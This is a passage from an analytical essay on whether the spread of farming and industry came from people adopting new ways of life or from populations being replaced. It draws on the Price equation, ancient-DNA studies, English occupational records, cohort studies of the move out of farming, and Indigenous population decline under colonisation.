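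The time step matters as much for plants as it did on route C. In the studies of US manufacturing that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that had opened within the past year had about 1% of employment, while those opened within the past ten years had 26%. Entry and exit can therefore account for more of the change when the interval is longer. If the unit were a single human life, nobody would be a continuer over 500 years, so the whole spread of farming would count as entry and exit, even on route A.

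### Choosing what to count

The choice of unit can also reverse the result for farmers. Suppose that the newcomers on route B settle among the locals in ten villages with identical histories, each starting with 10 farmers and 100 foragers. If we count people, differential growth accounts for the entire rise of 0.859. If we count villages, it accounts for none of the rise, because the villages all began with the same share of farmers and grew equally fast. The rise then appears as change within villages, and someone who saw only the village figures might report that ten communities had adopted farming, even though no forager had. Frank notes that one can apply the equation again inside each group, and doing so here would show the growth of the farmers' families.

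We also have to decide what counts as descent. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the equation works for learning and culture as well as for genes, and Frank stresses that how we assign descendants to ancestors can be arbitrary. Suppose the 100 converts on route C learned to farm from the newcomers. If we trace farmers to their teachers instead of their parents, all 9,500 go back to the 100 newcomers, and the whole rise of 0.859 becomes differential growth. This is a sensible way to follow farming, but reading the result as a history of the people would be a serious mistake.

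### Accounting without causes

The Price equation holds for any history because it follows from the definitions of its symbols. Some critics think this makes it empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that. His reply is fair up to a point, because the equation defines what counts as growth and as change within a line, which people who argue about the spread of farming often leave vague. But he agrees that it predicts nothing. To fill it in, one must already know the start, the end and the lines of descent.

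It doesn't identify causes either. The farmers on route B may have multiplied because grain fed more children, or the newcomers may have killed the foragers, either directly or through disease. The growth term is 0.859 in every case, as long as the numbers of descendants are the same. It would also be 0.859 for a style of pottery that the newcomers brought with them and only their descendants used, even if the pottery had no effect on how many children they had. The lineage term has the same limit. On route A, it would be 0.95 whether the foragers took up farming because it made life easier or because the game had run out and they were starving.

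## How farming spread: learning, migration and mixture

For most of the twentieth century, archaeologists had pots, houses, seeds and bones, but could not trace lines of descent. When barley and sickles appeared in a valley where people had hunted deer, either farmers had moved in or the hunters had learned from somebody, and the finds usually fitted both explanations. The objection to the succession argument is strongest if farming usually spread by learning, and archaeologists have argued for over a century about whether it did.

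### Pots and people

In 1911 the German archaeologist Gustaf Kossinna argued that an area with its own distinct style of objects always corresponded to a particular people. On this view, archaeologists could trace a people's movements by its pots. Kossinna used this rule to trace Germanic peoples deep into prehistory. After his death in 1931, the Nazis used it to claim land in eastern Europe where supposedly Germanic objects had been found.

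The rule depends on pottery passing from parent to child, as genes do. But a potter can copy a neighbour's bowls, or buy them. After the Second World War many archaeologists dropped the rule, partly because of how the Nazis had used it, and by the 1970s many in Britain and the United States were reluctant to explain any change by migration. "Pots are not people" became a standard warning. New pots indeed don't prove that new people arrived, but some post-war archaeologists went further than the warning justifies and assumed that the old inhabitants had stayed.

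LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, describe two rival explanations of how farming crossed Europe. Under *cultural diffusion*, which Edmonson applied to the question in 1961, foragers learned to farm by living near farmers. Under *demic diffusion*, which the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza proposed in 1971, farmers had large families, some of their children moved a short way to find land, and over many generations their descendants spread across the continent.

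Demic diffusion has a simple mathematical form. If a population grows at a rate a, and its members scatter at random, the edge of the area they occupy moves at a steady speed:

v = 2√(aD)

D measures how widely people scatter. LaPolice and colleagues assume that the population grows by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years or so, as it might where good land is still plentiful. For the edge to move at 1 km a year, D then has to be about 8.3 square kilometres a year. At that rate, people would typically move about 20 km per generation along the line of advance, roughly a day's walk, so farmers could cross a continent without anyone setting out to do so.

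Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza compared the dates of the earliest farming sites with their distances from the Near East, and found that farming had advanced at about 1 km a year. Later researchers put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3 km. This rate matched the formula, so demic diffusion was fast enough to explain the spread. Learning remained possible too, because foragers who copied their neighbours could have passed farming along at a similar speed.

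The first ancient DNA evidence seemed to support the idea that farming spread by learning. *Mitogenomes from Two Uncommon Haplogroups Mark Late Glacial/Postglacial Expansions* (2013) describes a study of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, in 24 skeletons from central Europe's earliest farming culture. A quarter of the skeletons had a maternal lineage that only 0.2% of modern Europeans share. The first farmers therefore seemed to have left few descendants, and modern Europeans to have come mostly from foragers who had learned to farm.

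But this reasoning compared the farmers only with people living today, not with the foragers. A lineage can become rare for many reasons in 7,000 years, including later migrations. When geneticists obtained DNA from European foragers, it was quite unlike that of the continent's early farmers. In 2010 the geneticist Wolfgang Haak and his colleagues published DNA from an ancient graveyard in Germany. Robinson (2010), in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West*, judged that they had made a strong case for migration but described the question as still controversial.

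### How geneticists estimate ancestry shares

Geneticists now work with far more of the genome. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019), in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, took samples from bones and teeth in which less than 2% of the DNA was human, and used molecular probes to pick out about 1.24 million positions where people are known to differ. To estimate ancestry, geneticists choose two possible source populations, A and B, and several more distant populations for comparison. If a group drew a share p of its ancestry from A and the rest from B, its genetic similarity to each comparison population should be a weighted average:

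similarity of the group = p × similarity of A + (1 − p) × similarity of B

Each comparison population gives one equation of this kind, and a computer program finds the single value of p that comes closest to satisfying all of them. If no value comes close, A and B were not the right sources. The result always depends on which sources the geneticists chose, and these are usually stand-ins for the actual ancestors, whose remains are unlikely to be found.

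### Farming without newcomers

Feldman and colleagues tested whether immigrants had brought farming to central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, where it appeared by about 8300 BC. They compared five early farmers from Boncuklu with a forager from Pınarbaşı who had died roughly 5,000 years earlier. The farmers drew 89.7% of their ancestry from a population related to that forager and 10.3% from one related to the early farmers of Iran. The standard error was 3.9 percentage points, so the local share could reasonably be between 82% and 97%. Anatolian farmers about 2,000 years later still drew more than three quarters of their ancestry from people like those at Boncuklu.

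This looks much more like route A in the invented region, where the locals themselves took up farming, than like route B, where newcomers multiplied. But the figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. Koptekin, Aydoğan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Anatolia*, modelled the people of Boncuklu as about 65% local and 35% related to early villagers of Upper Mesopotamia, to the east. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the choice of the second source. If the newcomers already resembled Anatolians, more of them would be needed to shift the locals' DNA by the same amount than if they had come from Iran. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* (2022) again found that a mixture of local foragers and an Iranian-related group would fit, so the data may not be enough to show which source is right. Most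 of the ancestry is local in every model, although most of these comparisons use a single skeleton to represent the foragers.

Further east, several populations seem to have developed farming or herding separately. Feldman and colleagues cite evidence that the people of the southern Levant and of the Zagros Mountains, on the border of Iraq and Iran, each remained genetically distinct throughout the transition. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran* (2016) reports the genome of a woman who lived about 10,000 years ago at Ganj Dareh, where people herded goats. Genetically, she most resembled the foragers of the Caucasus and differed clearly from the farmers of Anatolia. If one expanding people had brought food production to the whole Near East, its early farmers and herders should have been more closely related than these groups were.

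Northern China may have had a similar history. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven people who lived near Beijing between 11,000 and 7,300 years ago. The oldest came from Donghulin, where excavators had found the earliest known charred millet seeds, and the others came from two later farming sites. Millet leaves a different chemical signature in bone from most other plants in the region, and the relevant measure rose from between −20 and −19 parts per thousand at Donghulin to between −14 and −11 at the later sites. So people's diets changed a great deal, but their ancestry changed much less. At one of the later sites it was still essentially that of Donghulin more than 3,000 years on, and at the other it was 70 to 80% local, with the rest related to populations around Mongolia and Lake Baikal.

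Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has a genome from this area that predates the use of millet. The people at Donghulin were already eating some, and they may have replaced earlier foragers. Another recent study assigned the oldest Donghulin skeleton to a very different lineage, which Yang and colleagues attribute to poorer data. Their study does at least show that people who ate a little millet had descendants or close relatives who ate a lot of it. When millet farming later spread to the Tibetan Plateau and towards the Yangtze River, migrants took their ancestry with them.

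Crops have also spread long distances without their growers. Yang and colleagues mention south-western North America, where maize passed from one group to the next rather than arriving with farmers from Mexico. In Gansu, in north-western China, wheat, barley, cattle and sheep arrived about 4,000 years ago, but a study of 149 ancient people found no genetic trace of the populations that had domesticated them, according to Anthropology.net's *Western Crops Reached Gansu Without Western People* (2026). Gansu is weaker evidence about foragers, though, because northern Chinese communities had already been growing millet for thousands of years, and adding wheat to millet is a smaller change than giving up hunting.

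### Learning, mixture and migration in the Aegean

Koptekin and colleagues found that farming spread by several of these routes in one region, one after another. They sequenced 30 new genomes from western and central Anatolia and compared them with 408 previously published ones. The oldest new genome came from a person who died around 7700 BC at Girmeler, in the south-west. People there lived in a settled community with plastered floors, sickle blades and wheat, about 700 years before full farming villages appeared in western Anatolia. But this person had the same kind of ancestry as foragers who had lived in Anatolia some 6,000 years earlier, and no detectable ancestry from the east. So people at Girmeler had probably learned new practices from their neighbours without marrying many of them.

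After about 7000 BC, farming villages spread across western Anatolia. Their inhabitants were a mixture of local people and groups from the east. Some of their descendants crossed the Aegean and moved on through Europe, where at first they mixed only a little with local foragers. *Ancient DNA reveals admixture history and endogamy in the prehistoric Aegean* (2023) concludes from a cemetery at Aposelemis that Crete's early farmers also seem to have come from Anatolia, but the role of the islands' foragers is still unknown.

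Koptekin and colleagues also tested Kossinna's rule. They recorded more than 50 traits, such as types of building and tool, at 16 early farming settlements, and measured how similar each pair of villages was in its objects and in its inhabitants' ancestry. Villages close together tended to have similar objects, but once the researchers allowed for distance, villages with more closely related inhabitants were no more alike in their objects than other villages were. The results support the archaeologists' old warning, quoted in the paper, that "pots don't equal people". But the test works only on villages within one region over a limited period. If farmers from Anatolia carried their whole way of life into a part of Europe where nobody had farmed, objects and ancestry would arrive together.

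### One farmer in a thousand

That seems to have happened across most of Europe. LaPolice and colleagues start from the finding that early farmers' ancestry exceeded 75% throughout the continent after farming arrived, and ask how much learning could have occurred without reducing that share further.

To find out, they built a simulation in which virtual farmers start in Anatolia and foragers occupy the rest of the map. Each person moves a few kilometres a year, competes for food, has children and dies. Markers on each person's chromosomes record how much of that person's ancestry comes from the original farmers. Foragers can also convert to farming, and the chance rises with the share of farmers nearby. They ran the simulation with conversion rates from zero to 0.5% a year and compared the results with the DNA of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. In the real data, the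 farmers' share of ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the starting point.

A rate of about 0.1% a year matched this best. At the front of the expansion, this means one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year. If a forager's yearly chance of converting was 0.1% multiplied by the share of farmers nearby, someone who spent 40 adult years completely surrounded by farmers had only about a 4% chance of becoming one.

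Marriage between farmers and foragers could have produced the same gradient. If no foragers had learned to farm, fewer than 2% of couples would have needed to be mixed. Some foragers probably learned and others married farmers, so each figure is closer to a maximum than to a best guess.

Earlier researchers had allowed for far more learning, up to 10% of farmers converting a forager each year, because they relied on the speed of the advance. LaPolice and colleagues show why speed is such a poor guide. They define the "cultural effect" as the part of the speed that learning accounts for:

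cultural effect = (actual speed − speed without learning) / actual speed

At the estimated rate of learning, the effect on the speed of farming's spread is 0.5%. Even several times as much learning would hardly change the speed, but it would greatly change the farmers' ancestry.

I would trust the rough size of the estimate more than its exact value.

The published margins of error are about 1% of the estimate either way, but they hold only if the simulation is correct. When LaPolice and colleagues changed the map, the death rates or the period of the skeletons, the estimate ranged from about 0.07% to 0.13% a year. Nobody knows how far prehistoric people moved, either. In all of these versions, learning still plays a very small part.

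The simulation can't show what happened to the foragers who didn't take up farming. Its virtual foragers lose out because they compete with farmers for land that supports about twenty times as many farmers as foragers. Real foragers may have moved away, had fewer children, caught diseases or died in fighting. Those who "learned" farming didn't necessarily choose it freely. LaPolice and colleagues note evidence of conflict in this period, and that farmers may have forced some foragers to change their way of life.

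### Local ancestry without much learning

The same simulation also casts doubt on the cases of local adoption. At conversion rates between 0.5% and 10% a year, farming still spread mainly because farmers multiplied and moved, but their ancestry did not spread across the continent with them. A convert's children farm too, and some of them settle the next stretch of land. Each new stretch starts with a little more local ancestry than the last, and hardly any of the original farmers' ancestry remains far from the starting point. A geneticist who found only local ancestry there might conclude that farming had spread by imitation. LaPolice and colleagues suggest that farming could have spread this way in the Near East, where Feldman and colleagues, among others, infer local adoption from genetic continuity.

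The disagreement is partly about what "demic" means. LaPolice and colleagues use the word to describe what drove the spread of farming, whereas the succession argument depends on whose descendants were alive afterwards. If most farmers in central Anatolia descended from local foragers, then farming did not replace the local population there, even if it spread mainly because farmers had large families. But the simulation does undermine any claim that most local foragers converted to farming, since a few converts could have left the same ancestry, as on route A.

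Western Anatolia also offers evidence beyond ancestry shares. The people of Girmeler had sickles and wheat centuries before eastern ancestry appeared in the region's known genomes. One skeleton with poorly preserved DNA is limited evidence, but this sequence is hard to explain by an advancing wave of farmers.

### Foragers who lived beside farmers

The people classed as Neolithic in the eastern Baltic were genetically continuous with earlier foragers, but they were probably not farming. Elsewhere the Neolithic is the age of the first farmers, but archaeologists in this region traditionally date its start by the appearance of pottery, which Baltic foragers made. The region once looked like the best European case of foragers adopting farming, and *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* (2018) describes it as a place where they did so without significant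 ancestry from farmers.

*The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* (2018) reports DNA from 38 ancient people from the eastern Baltic, Russia and Sweden. It finds that foraging remained the main way of life in the eastern Baltic until about 3000 BC. Migrants from the steppe north of the Black Sea then brought herding and some farming. *Diet, cuisine and consumption practices of the first farmers* (2019) dates the first domestic animals in the south-east of the region to about 2900–2400 BC and the first crops to around 1300 BC.

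Even then, many foragers did not switch. *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* (2023) examined food residues in pots and the chemistry of human bones from the north-eastern Baltic. The local people shared the region with herders and farmers for nearly a thousand years, which gave them about forty generations to copy their neighbours. They went on hunting, fishing and gathering, and the paper finds no sign that they had begun to farm. Perhaps the fishing was too good to give up, since farming did poorly that far north.

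In southern Scandinavia, farmers from central Europe introduced farming around 4000 BC, but one local man may have changed his way of life soon afterwards. Excavators found his skeleton in a shell heap on the Danish island of Sejerø in 1956. He died around 3800 BC, about a century after farming reached nearby Zealand, and all his ancestry was local. Because teeth form at different ages, they record what a person ate while growing up. According to Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old Danish hunter-gatherer lived through the arrival of the first farmers* (2026), this man's diet shifted from seafood to food from the land in his teens, and the researchers think farmers probably produced the new food. Kuta's *From a Small Island in Denmark, This Man Lived Through the Transition* (2026) places the change in adulthood.

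This is a rare case in which the evidence covers one person's life through the transition, but eating farm food doesn't prove that someone farmed. *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* (2023) finds that foragers in Denmark and northern Germany probably obtained dairy products from farmers before they had any livestock themselves. The man from Sejerø may have herded cattle, worked for people who did, or exchanged fish for beef.

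### Farmers' daughters in the Low Countries

The clearest European case of partial adoption of farming comes from the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and north-western Germany. Archaeology Magazine's *DNA Study Reveals Survival and Persistence of Low Countries Hunter-Gatherers* (2026) reports on a study of 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BC. From about 4500 BC, local foragers took up some farming practices while continuing to fish, hunt and gather wild plants. High levels of forager ancestry persisted until around 2500 BC.

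Women seem to have brought much of the knowledge. According to LiFO's *Αρχαίο DNA αποκαλύπτει πώς οι γυναίκες βοήθησαν στην αλλαγή της προϊστορικής Ευρώπης* (2026), a Greek report on the study, about three quarters of the maternal lineages in the Belgian remains came from farming populations, while the paternal lineages came mainly from foragers. Women from farming villages had apparently married into forager communities and raised their children there. Of the five routes, this is absorption by intermarriage, except that the farmers joined the foragers, whose community gradually changed.

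SciTechDaily's *Ancient DNA Reveals Europe's Last Hunter-Gatherers Survived Thousands of Years Longer* (2026) describes the farmers' genetic contribution as minimal. That is hard to reconcile with the maternal lineages. If three quarters of the mothers and none of the fathers in a community came from farming families, three eighths of the children's ancestry would come from farmers. "Minimal" may describe the region as a whole better than the Belgian sites, or it may only mean small by European standards.

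Foragers' descendants joined farming societies elsewhere too, but often much later. Richards and Pala, who took part in the Low Countries study, write in *Ancient DNA Shatters the Simple Story of Europe's Origins* (2026) that Europe's first farmers interacted little with local foragers. Over the next 1,000 to 2,000 years, forager ancestry among farmers rose from about 10% to 30–40% in some regions. If mixing alone caused this rise, 22–33% of the later farmers' ancestry must have come from foragers who had stayed outside the farming population until then. At a few sites in France and Germany, the forager share was over 60%.

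LaPolice and colleagues treat this late mixing as having happened after the expansion, and consider their lower estimate of 0.07% a year the best guide to the expansion itself. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how farming first crossed Europe, but it makes the conclusion about adoption depend on the period covered. Soon after the farmers arrived, foragers had contributed very little to the farming population. A thousand years or more later, their contribution had reached a third in some places, through mixing with later generations of foragers.

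### Africa

The spread of farming also affected African populations in different ways. Koptekin and colleagues cite North Africa as a place where indigenous people took up farming through contact with farming communities. In Ethiopia, forager populations did not all shrink in the same way when farming spread, contrary to a common assumption about foragers.

The Bantu expansion, by contrast, was largely a movement of people. Over the last 4,000 to 5,000 years, speakers of Bantu languages spread from the border region of Nigeria and Cameroon across much of central, eastern and southern Africa, and most of them became farmers. Bantu speakers who live thousands of kilometres apart share a good deal of recent ancestry, which would be surprising if only languages and crops had spread. Some groups also have substantial ancestry from the foragers and herders the migrants met.

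| Region | Main route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Central Anatolia | Mostly local adoption | 65% or 90% local ancestry at Boncuklu, depending on the model |
| Northern China | Probably local development | 70% to nearly 100% local ancestry at two early farming sites |
| Western Anatolia | Learning, then mixture | Local ancestry at Girmeler around 7700 BC, mixed villages after 7000 BC |
| Most of Europe | Migration and growth of farmers | Over 75% farmer ancestry |
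| Low Countries | Partial adoption and intermarriage | About three quarters of maternal lineages at Belgian sites from farmers |
| Eastern Baltic | Migration of herders | Foragers and farmers side by side for nearly 1,000 years |

### Humans replaced by other humans

Hanson's view that many of the new farmers were foragers who had switched to farming fits Anatolia well, and probably northern China, but fits most of Europe poorly. In most of Europe, the succession argument's third premise, that the new form displaced the people who had carried the old one, is largely true even in the settlers' sense.

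Yet the farmers who spread through Europe were largely descended from foragers. Their ancestors in Anatolia had taken up farming over many centuries, and the descendants then outnumbered other foragers further west. Time may explain the difference. People in western Anatolia could try out settled life and wheat for generations before large villages appeared, whereas a forager on the Danube met a growing population that already had crops, herds and a need for land. The Baltic foragers complicate this explanation, because they had plenty of time and still didn't farm.

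Populations were also replaced without any comparable change in how people lived. Around 4,400 years ago, people of the Bell Beaker culture moved from the Continent into Britain. According to Richards and Pala, they replaced about 90% of the existing farmers. The newcomers had metal and different customs, but they too lived on crops and livestock. A more productive way of life was therefore not necessary for one people to replace another. Nor was it sufficient, since farming spread in Anatolia without replacing the local population.

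In all of these cases, both the newcomers and the people they replaced were modern humans. A farmer's daughter could marry a forager and teach their children to grow grain, and foragers' descendants could still join farming villages a thousand years after the first farmers arrived. A defender of the succession argument could still cite Europe, where foragers were capable of farming but most seem to have left few descendants among the farmers who came after them.

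## How industry spread: workers, their children and colonised peoples

It is easier to find out who became the industrial population than who became the first farmers, because clerks and clergymen were already recording people's occupations when industry spread. Their records cover England from the fourteenth century, and modern censuses cover dozens of countries that industrialised later.

### Men's work in England and Wales since 1381

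The Cambridge historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor co-founded a project that estimates what share of men worked in each part of the economy. It uses poll tax returns for 1381, wills and lists of dead people's goods for 1601 to 1801, baptism registers for about 1817, and the census from 1841. Wills over-represent the rich, and farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to leave such papers. Sebastian Keibek, who worked on the project, corrected for this by comparing wills with baptism registers in parishes where both survive. The table combines farming shares from Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, with manufacturing shares from Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*

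| Year | Men in farming | Men in manufacturing and construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1381 | 78% | 17% |
| 1601 | 64% | 30% |
| 1701 | 47% | 43% |
| 1761 | 43% | Much as in 1701 |
| 1851 | 28% | Much as in 1701 |
| 1911 | 11% | Much as in 1701 |

Shaw-Taylor (2026) argues in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* that the main shift during the Industrial Revolution, between about 1750 and 1850, was from farming into services. If Shaw-Taylor is right, England had most of its industrial workforce two generations before it had factories. These men were weavers working at home, shoemakers, tailors, carpenters and blacksmiths. Historians long believed that the move into manufacturing happened during the Industrial Revolution, and the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho still uses older figures that fit this view. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he has industry rising from 18.5%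 of male employment in 1700 to 47.3% in 1840.

So there were two changes, and different people lived through each. Over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, farming families put more of their members into hand trades. Later, machines took over much of the work of people already in industry. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, and power looms had taken nearly all their trade by the 1850s. Many older weavers kept weaving for shrinking pay while younger people found other work.

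According to Shaw-Taylor, 1.7 times as many people worked in farming in 1851 as in 1600, so the falling share of men in farming does not show that farmers left the land. If the shares for men are close to those for all workers, the whole workforce grew nearly fourfold in that time, and the part outside farming nearly eightfold. Farming families could send most of their extra children into other work and still increase in number. This fits Hanson's finding that industry complemented farming.

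Few of the new workers came from abroad. In 1851 people born in Ireland, the largest group of immigrants, made up about 3% of the population of England and Wales. But the new workers were not necessarily farmers' children, since families already in industry could have had more children than farmers did. Shaw-Taylor notes that the industrial counties grew very fast in the eighteenth century while the farming counties grew slowly. Migration from farming to industrial counties would explain this, but so would larger families in the industrial counties.

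Big towns grew mostly through migration, because deaths there usually exceeded births until modern sanitation. E. A. Wrigley, the project's other founder, calculated that between 1650 and 1750 London must have taken in the survivors of at least 17% of all births in England. The answer is less clear for the countryside. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that Europe's wage-earning class grew largely because wage earners had many surviving children, and less because peasants lost their land. On his account, the spread of wage labour was partly differential growth, although peasants and wage earners were both European villagers who often married each other.

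### Gregory Clark and the children of the rich

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, made a bolder demographic claim in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He used English wills, mostly from the decades around 1600, to count how many living children men of different wealth left. The richest left about twice as many as the poorest. The economy was growing too slowly to give all the rich men's children a place at the top, so many moved down into humbler occupations. Clark thinks they took habits such as patience, hard work and thrift with them, through upbringing or genes. After several centuries, the English would have become better suited to industrial life because so many descended from people with these habits.

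If he is right, part of the apparent adoption was replacement within a population. The ordinary English families of 1300 would have declined as a share of the population relative to better-off families, and some of the change would belong to the growth term of the Price equation.

How far their share of the population fell depends heavily on how long rich families stayed rich. Suppose the richest tenth of the population doubles its numbers in each generation, while everyone else shrinks just enough to keep the total steady. The children of the original rich then make up 20% of the next generation. If those children spread evenly through all ranks, their descendants' share stays at 20%. If instead they and their descendants fill the richest tenth in every later generation and marry only each other, the share reaches about 72% after ten generations.

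The economists Samuel Bowles and Deirdre McCloskey objected that children resemble their parents too weakly for such an advantage to build up over centuries, so a rich man's grandchildren would be much like anybody else's. Clark replied in effect with *The Son Also Rises* (2014), in which he traced rare surnames and concluded that families keep their social position for far longer than ordinary comparisons of fathers and sons suggest. Other economists dispute his inference from surnames to families.

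His sources are also unrepresentative. Labourers seldom left wills, as the Cambridge project found, so the "poor" in his sample had more to leave than most poor men did. Married men with property are also a bad guide to people who never married. David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) allowed for those who stayed single or had no children. They still found a demographic advantage, but for craftsmen and traders rather than gentlemen, as the middle ranks had the most descendants, ahead of the very rich.

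The argument is weakest where it connects the surviving children to industry. Clark inferred the spread of patience and thrift from falling interest rates, rising literacy and similar signs, which have other possible causes. He did not observe these traits in anybody's descendants. Robert Allen, another economic historian, has an explanation for Britain's early start that would work with any population. He argues that high wages and cheap coal made it worth paying for labour-saving machines.

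### South Korea in 27 years

South Korea gives a cleaner test because it industrialised later and quickly, which left less time for differences in family size to matter. According to its labour surveys, 63% of workers were in farming, forestry and fishing in 1963, 34% in 1980 and 18% in 1990. The same decline took more than 250 years in England and Wales.

Faster population growth among non-farming families could not have caused this shift. If nobody had left farming, those families would have had to grow nearly 8% a year faster than farming ones to raise the non-farming share from 37% to 82% in 27 years. No human population has come close to that through births. Immigration doesn't explain the shift either, because foreigners were a tiny part of the population in 1990. The people who worked in South Korea's shipyards and offices had farmed earlier in their lives, or their parents or grandparents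 had.

This doesn't strictly contradict Clark's thesis, because he thought similar selection had happened in East Asia, only more weakly. But if a country can industrialise within a generation once it has machines to copy and schools to train people, then centuries of selection explain at most why Britain industrialised first.

In a 1995 study of the country's workforce, the economists Dae-Il Kim and Robert Topel found that young people entering work were central to farming's decline. Older farmers tended to stay where they were.

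### Farmers who stayed and children who left

This pattern is common. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, used censuses and labour surveys from 52 countries (9 rich, 24 middle-income and 19 poor) to separate people who left farming from people who never started. They studied men aged 25 to 59, using data that covered an average of 27 years per country. They left women out because in many countries too few had paid jobs for the method to work.

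The method groups men by year of birth. If each group's farming share falls as the group gets older, men are leaving farming during their working lives. If each group's share stays level but younger groups start lower, then farming is shrinking because sons do something else. In each country they fitted the equation

log(farming share of a birth group in a given year) = year effect + birth-group effect

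The year effects measure how quickly men of all ages were leaving farming. The rest of the decline comes from younger birth groups replacing older ones. Unlike the Price equation, this method doesn't trace anybody's descendants, so it can't show whether a young clerk's father was a farmer.

On average, the farming share fell by 2.11% a year. Men leaving farming during their working lives accounted for 0.92 points of this, and new birth groups accounted for the rest, or 56% of the decline. That figure was nearly the same in rich, middle-income and poor countries, but individual countries differed much more. In Brazil, many men in every birth group left farming as they aged. In Indonesia, there was no general movement out of farming within birth groups, and the farming share fell mainly because younger men were less likely to take up farming.

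Porzio and colleagues also give a lower figure of 38%. They suspected that older men find it harder to change jobs, because they would have to move house or learn a trade late in life. Their first equation counted the effect of these obstacles as a difference between generations, so they added terms for age, assuming that age makes no difference in the first few years of a career. Differences between generations then accounted for 38%, which they interpret mainly as the effect of younger men's better education. In the journal version, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) summarise the contribution of new birth groups as "nearly half".

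The 56% is the better figure for who converted. A man of 50 who wanted a factory job but couldn't move to the city still did not convert.

The yearly rates also suggest that most farmers in these countries kept farming through their working lives as farming declined. If a group's farming share falls by 0.92% a year, it will be about 27% lower at age 59 than at 25. So if nobody took up farming after 25, about 73 of every 100 men farming at that age would still be farming at 59. Some of the other 27 may have stopped working altogether, because the share is of all men in the group, employed or not.

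In *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (2017), Schoellman and Hobijn found much the same for moves between all the main sectors in 47 countries. More than half of the change took place between birth groups. Within groups, half of the change happened by age 30 and most by age 40, so less than a quarter of the total came from people over 30.

These studies probably understate how many people experienced both ways of life. Porzio and colleagues first observe a man at 25, so a boy who herded his father's goats until he was 18 and then took a job in a cement works will appear in their data as someone who never farmed, even though he made the change himself. Censuses also record different people each time, so one man's move to the city and another's return to the village cancel out.

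So many people did live through industrialisation, but they did so in three different ways. Some changed their work as adults. Others grew up on a farm and left before their careers began. The largest group of existing farmers kept farming, perhaps with a radio and a tractor, while their children went elsewhere. None of this amounts to population replacement, but it makes industrialisation a poor precedent for the idea that adults generally retrain when a new social form arrives.

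### What schooling did

Children were able to leave farming partly because they had more schooling. Porzio and colleagues found that an extra year of average schooling in a birth group was associated with about 10% less farming, after allowing for each country's long-term trend. That could be a coincidence of timing, or parents might have kept children in school because they expected office jobs. To test these explanations, the researchers checked whether children who were of school age during 33 school reforms and 77 political upheavals later did different work.

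Mozambique is their clearest example. Its war of independence from Portugal, from 1964 to 1975, disrupted the schools, and average schooling stopped rising for children who should have started school in those years. As adults, they were more likely to farm than expected from the earlier trend. After independence, the new government expanded free education, and both trends reversed.

Porzio and colleagues estimated, however, that growth in education and skills could account for only about 20% of the move out of farming. Their estimate allows for the fact that when many educated people look for office work at once, office wages fall and farming becomes more attractive to the rest. They also attribute about half of the growth in education and skills to the economic change itself, since parents and governments invest more in schools when there are jobs for the pupils.

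### Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia

Settlers from Britain and other European countries brought a new economy to North America and Australia, but the people already living there mostly did not become its workforce. Estimates of how many died or disappeared from the records vary enormously because nobody counted the original populations.

| Region | Population before colonisation | Lowest point | Implied fall |
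|---|---|---|---|
| North America, north of Mexico | 900,000 to 18 million | About 375,000, around 1900 | 58% to 98% |
| Australia | About 300,000 to over 1 million | About 75,000, in the early 1930s | 75% to over 92% |

The lowest estimate of North America's population before European contact is the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's, from 1939, and the highest is Henry Dobyns's, from 1983. Most later estimates fall between about 2 and 7 million. The highest figures rest partly on the assumption that epidemics killed most people before any European counted them, so they aren't independent evidence of how deadly the epidemics were. Even the lowest estimates imply that the Indigenous population fell by more than half, while the settlers and their descendants grew to many millions. This is population replacement on a scale comparable to the spread of farming in Europe.

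Disease probably caused the largest share of the deaths. An epidemic between 1616 and 1619 killed a large part of the coastal population of New England before the Plymouth colonists landed. Smallpox broke out near Sydney in 1789, little more than a year after the first British convicts arrived. But people who have lost their food stores or hunting grounds are more likely to die of infections, so the violence often contributed to deaths from disease.

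California has some of the best evidence on killing. The historian Benjamin Madley estimated that its indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, and he documented between about 9,500 and 16,000 killings from 1846 to 1873, equal to 8% to 13% of the fall. The true number of killings is probably higher, since many left no record. A population also falls when people who are starving or in forced labour have few children. Lyndall Ryan and her colleagues counted more than 10,000 Aboriginal people killed in frontier massacres in Australia, which is also a minimum.

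Expulsion removed peoples from a region without necessarily ending them. In 1838 American soldiers began to drive about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes in the south-east to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died, although some historians put the number higher. The Cherokee were already farmers, some owned mills, and they had published a newspaper and adopted a written constitution. The settlers took their land even though they had taken up much of the settlers' way of life. This counts against the view that people who take up a new social form will share in it.

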